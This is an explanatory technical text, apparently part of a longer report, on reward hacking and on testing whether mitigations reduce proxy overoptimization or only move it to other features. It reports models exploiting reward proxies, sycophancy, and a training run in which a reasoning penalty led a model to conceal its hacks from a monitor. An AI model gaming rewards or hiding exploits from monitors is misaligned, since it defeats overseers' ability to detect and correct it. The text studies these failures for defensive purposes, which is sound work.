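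ReQueST reduces selected proxy error but not error in the world model. If the world model wrongly predicts that an exploit leads to an excellent outcome, the user will correctly label the imagined outcome as good, so the reward model learns nothing about the danger. The agent also plans with the same world model, so it can make the same mistake when it acts.

### Correcting the model itself

People may be able to correct a world model's predictions as well as its rewards. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare two imagined sequences by realism rather than success. For example, a model of a maze might wrongly let the agent pass through a wall. A person asked which route is better might choose the one through the wall because it is shorter, and a reward trained on that answer would encourage the exploit. They would reject that route if asked which is more realistic.

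The method turns these judgments into a training signal for the world model by assuming that the probability of judging sequence A more realistic than sequence B is

(probability of A under the model) / (probability of A + probability of B).

Training raises the probability the model assigns to sequences judged realistic. RENEW directs the questions toward states where the predictions of an ensemble of world models differ.

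The table shows the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes, before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

| Maze | Before | Questions from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Choosing the comparisons carefully also prevented some damage to the model. On the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons from random states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Comparisons carry little information, though. A model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to reach roughly the same error as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

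These experiments measure the model's accuracy, not the true reward of a policy optimized inside the corrected model. A maze model that gets 97% of transitions right may still predict with high confidence that one wall is passable, and one such error is enough for a planner to exploit. RENEW looks for errors where the ensemble is uncertain, so it can miss a false transition that every member confidently predicts. The labels also came from a program with access to the true dynamics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect people to spot obvious violations of physics easily, but have not yet tested this with human labelers.

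This kind of correction is important for large video models. Zidan and colleagues describe systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos as simulators for interactive environments and physical AI. They list accumulating prediction errors and the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's unsolved problems. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Motamed and colleagues in which large video models still produced objects that passed through solid surfaces or vanished between frames. They also cite WorldModelBench (2025), whose 67,000 human annotations showed that such violations are common and that people judge them reliably. Both studies evaluated only the videos, so they show that the models make errors a policy could exploit, but they don't measure how much true reward a policy trained inside such a model would lose.

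## How can one tell whether a mitigation reduced the pressure or moved it?

A developer can tell whether a mitigation reduced the pressure or moved it by optimizing one policy with the mitigation and one without it, then comparing their answers for true quality and for each feature that the proxy might overrate. Tests on a fixed set of examples can't show which happened, even when the developer knows the true quality of every example. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for mitigations that correct a single bias in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers.

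### How a single-feature correction works

The developer first lists some measurable features of an answer, such as its length and how confident it sounds. They then find the weighted sum of these features that best matches the proxy's scores on the audit distribution. The weight on length estimates how many points the proxy gives for each extra unit of length when the other features stay the same. The correction subtracts those points:

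corrected score = proxy reward − (weight on length × length).

If the developer repeats the fit on the same examples, the weight on length will be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged, so an audit for length bias on those examples will always pass.

The correction can still be wrong for other answers. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the proxy's reward for length follows a curve, so the estimated slope depends on the lengths of the audit examples, even with the same proxy and reference policy. If the examples' average length matches the reference policy's, the correction lowers the true reward by 0.10. If they average 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated slope has the opposite sign, and the correction raises the true reward by 0.14.

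### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies that the original and corrected scores would produce under the same KL penalty. They call a feature *spurious* if, on the audit distribution, it adds no information about true reward once the other features are known.

| Outcome | True reward | Spurious features that the correction didn't target |
|---|---|---|
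| Success | Rises | No change |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | No change | No change |

Substitution includes cases where the policy exploits another feature less than before, whereas relocation requires selected error to rise on another route. Relocation can also occur in a contaminated success, if the correction adds more true reward than the new exploitation removes.

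### Why an audit can't distinguish them

The proof uses three features, which could be length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the proxy is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from that sum. Under the reference policy, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

With a KL penalty, rewarding length also raises any feature that tends to accompany length in the reference policy's answers. When the correction stops rewarding length, each of the other features therefore changes on average by

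−(its correlation with length) / β.

These are the results for four reference policies with β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

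All four cases use the same audit examples, proxy, correction and true reward, so any score calculated from the audit is also the same, whether it measures ranking accuracy, win rate or correlation with the true reward. The cases differ only in how features occur together in the reference policy's answers, and the audit examples are not drawn from those answers.

In the substitution case, selected error from length falls from 1 to 0, while selected error from confidence rises from 0.5 to 1. The correction therefore reduces total selected error from 1.5 to 1, but relocates some of it from length to confidence. Average quality also falls from 1.5 to 1, because length was helping to select good answers.

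The proof doesn't apply if the audit examples are the reference policy's own answers. A developer who had enough of those answers to each prompt, and knew their true quality, could reweight them using the KL formula and calculate the outcome in advance. But a sample of practical size can easily miss a rare exploit, and most public benchmarks for reward models use answers from other sources.

Ranking scores also don't reflect changes in scale. Doubling every proxy score leaves the ranking unchanged, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β. In the small example at β = 1, doubling the scores would lower the true reward from −0.92 to −9.28. A correction can change the scale in either direction. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, removing a feature increases the typical size of the scores by about 26%, which strengthens the optimization. Repeating the comparison at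 the original scale separates this effect from the effect of removing the feature.

### What does distinguish them

One can identify a mitigation's outcome by measuring how average true reward and the average of each untargeted spurious feature change in the optimized policies. These measurements are enough because the outcomes are defined by those changes. In practice, it is hard to measure true reward on the policies' answers and to choose which features to track.

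Samples also differ by chance, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds the margin of error. With ten independent features and 95% margins, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change when none has. They accept these false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a real shift.

A developer also needs to know how large the changes are. Suppose again that the exploit in the small example has two equally common forms, invented sources and flattery, and that the designers correct the score for invented sources from 5 to −10. The table shows the KL-penalized optimum before and after the correction.

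| KL coefficient | Invented sources | Flattery | Mean true reward | Total selected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.57% → 0% | 0.57% → 0.57% | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.15 → 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 5.6% → 0% | 5.6% → 6.0% | −0.92 → −0.38 | 1.67 → 0.89 |
| β = 0.5 | 46.6% → 0% | 46.6% → 87.1% | −9.28 → −8.65 | 13.95 → 13.06 |
| No penalty | 50% → 0% | 50% → 100% | −10 → −10 | 14.99 → 14.99 |

Under weaker optimization (β = 1), the correction removes almost half the total selected error and flattery barely increases. Under stronger optimization (β = 0.5), it removes only 6% of the error and flattery nearly doubles. Both results count as contaminated successes in the classification. A correction tested under weak optimization can therefore look much better than it will be under strong optimization.

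### A length penalty that changed more than length

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty in training. They trained the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version for 600 steps with four random seeds and kept the KL coefficient at 0.02 in all runs.

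| Measurement | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the mitigation had fully succeeded.

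The penalty caused these changes, but it is less clear whether it moved the optimization to confidence. The 0.04 rise in confidence adds selected error only if the reward model scores confident answers too highly, which this experiment didn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues cite other studies in which reward models scored hedged answers lower. But shorter answers also have less room for hedging, and cutting text could hurt accuracy directly. Scoring the same answers in confident and hedged wording would help separate these explanations.

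The experiment also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A separate study examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy, but in the training experiment there was no significant change in how often the model gave in to users. A correlation between two features can suggest where pressure might move, but only a test on the optimized policy can confirm it.

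### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published methods on five reward models, using the corrected scores to choose among several answers to each prompt. One method, from Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

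That figure pools answers to different prompts, while a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1 and 0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, but for each prompt the shorter answer scores one point higher.

In the re-test, the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers within AlpacaEval prompts after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On grade-school mathematics, all five corrected models favored longer answers. AlpacaEval win rates fell below the uncorrected baseline for two reward models and rose for two others. Mathematics accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

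The second method, which Fein and Lamparth had helped develop, finds the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a bias and removes that direction. It improved true performance for only four of the five reward models, so a developer has to test a correction with the reward model they plan to use.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. In five, including these two, true performance fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better performance from the optimized policy but didn't track a stated list of features the mitigation didn't target. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the optimized policy's true performance changed. None of the 30 gave enough evidence to show a clean success, and none measured confidence in the policy's answers. Many of the methods may still have worked, but their published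 tests can't rule out relocation.

Better scores on a reward-model benchmark don't show whether a mitigation reduced the pressure or moved it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy.

Testing the optimized policy also has limits. It can rule out relocation only to features on the developer's list, and comparing averages misses some changes even in those. If a policy becomes overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the other half, its average confidence may stay the same. Some features are also partly useful. Length can reflect padding or a more complete answer, so a correction that removes all credit for length can lower true quality without any relocation. A developer can check for this by also testing a partial correction. If it produces higher true quality than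 both the full correction and no correction, the full correction was too strong.

### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

A mitigation can also move exploitation to where a monitor can't detect it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The run didn't contribute to any production model. The detailed figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

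During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a monitor that looked for those words would have shown a large improvement. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

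In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it caused more hacking, because hacking can increase during training for other reasons.

The accident also damaged a way of measuring the problem. Reading a model's written reasoning can help developers find exploits, but the reasoning becomes less reliable once training rewards the model for how it looks. Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts the company's disclosure that it had exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's written reasoning to the reward function. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. The article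 warns that accidental pressure on behavior meant to be held out of training can make evaluations badly misleading.

### Does every added checker become another target?

One argument against relying on more checkers is that each becomes part of the reward. If training uses a unit test, a reward model and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the policy maximizes their combined score, which is still an imperfect proxy. Each new checker blocks some exploits, but a more capable policy searches more widely, and longer tasks offer more ways to cheat. The policy can also get feedback from the checkers throughout training, while people can supply only a limited number of new labels. On this view, patching the reward only delays exploitation.

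The first step is true by definition whenever a checker's output affects training. Skalse and colleagues' theorem also supports the second, because adding checkers makes the combined reward safe to optimize only if they remove every relevant error. Google's result shows a policy adapting to a checker in this way.

But the delay can be valuable. Suppose a checker in the small example catches nine exploits in ten and gives them very low scores, so that only 0.01% of the reference policy's answers are exploits that still score 5. With best-of-100, the true reward rises from −0.05 to 0.89. At 1,000 draws it is back to −0.05, and a pure maximizer still earns −10. The checker lets the developer draw ten times as many answers for the same risk of an exploit. A second checker would allow another tenfold increase if it independently caught nine in ten of the remaining exploits, but it would add nothing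 if it missed the same ones as the first.

The evidence from training is similar. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training mainly delayed overoptimization, but Bakshi and Bose's combination of relabeling and an uncertainty penalty beat the cloned policy on the drawer task. These results contradict the idea that patches only move errors, though neither study tests far more capable policies.

The argument also applies differently to restraint and to independent checks. A quantilizer's 1/q limit holds even if its proxy has errors that no checker catches. A checker that isn't used in training puts no direct pressure on the policy, as in Google's comparison run. Some pressure returns if developers repeatedly keep only the policies that pass the check, because they are then selecting for policies that can fool it. A final test should therefore use a measure that wasn't used to train, tune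 or choose the policy.

### What a test should measure

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward with best-of-n or a short training run and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after the correction, and using at least two reference policies from different model families. With some additions, the same approach works for all five kinds of mitigation. A test should report:

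- **True gain and selected error.** Independent judges should score answers from the reference policy and from policies optimized with and without the mitigation. Proxy scores should be on the same scale as the judges' scores, and the test should report the original proxy as well as any altered version.
- **Error by route.** For distinct exploits, this is how much more often each one occurs, multiplied by its proxy error. For a feature such as length, it is the change in the feature's average multiplied by how much the proxy overpays for it.
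- **Several strengths of optimization.** These should include the strength planned for actual use. The comparison should also include the best result from stopping early without the mitigation.
- **Distance from the reference policy.** The test should compare policies at equal KL as well as at the end of training. For quantilizers and chi-squared penalties, the test should also report the largest density ratios it can estimate.
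- **Variation between runs.** The results should cover several random seeds and give margins of error for true reward and for each feature.

Each mitigation also needs a check where its own protection is weakest:

| Mitigation | Additional measurement |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer | How often the policy makes errors that are already common under the reference policy, and how often harmful sequences of actions occur |
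| KL penalty | Which parts of an answer account for the KL, and whether a few extreme scores account for most of the proxy gain |
| Reward-model ensemble | True quality of answers that every member scores highly |
| Uncertainty-aware reward | True quality of high-scoring answers with low measured uncertainty |
| Learned world model | Predicted proxy reward, actual proxy reward and true reward for the same plans, including rewards after the last imagined step |

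For a world model, comparing the three rewards under the reference and optimized policies separates selected model error from selected proxy error.

People should also read the optimized policy's highest-scoring answers without a fixed list of faults to look for, because pressure may have moved to a feature nobody thought to measure. If they find a new exploit, the developer can measure it in all the policies, including those trained without the mitigation. This shows whether the mitigation made the exploit more common or whether it was already there and earlier tests had missed it.
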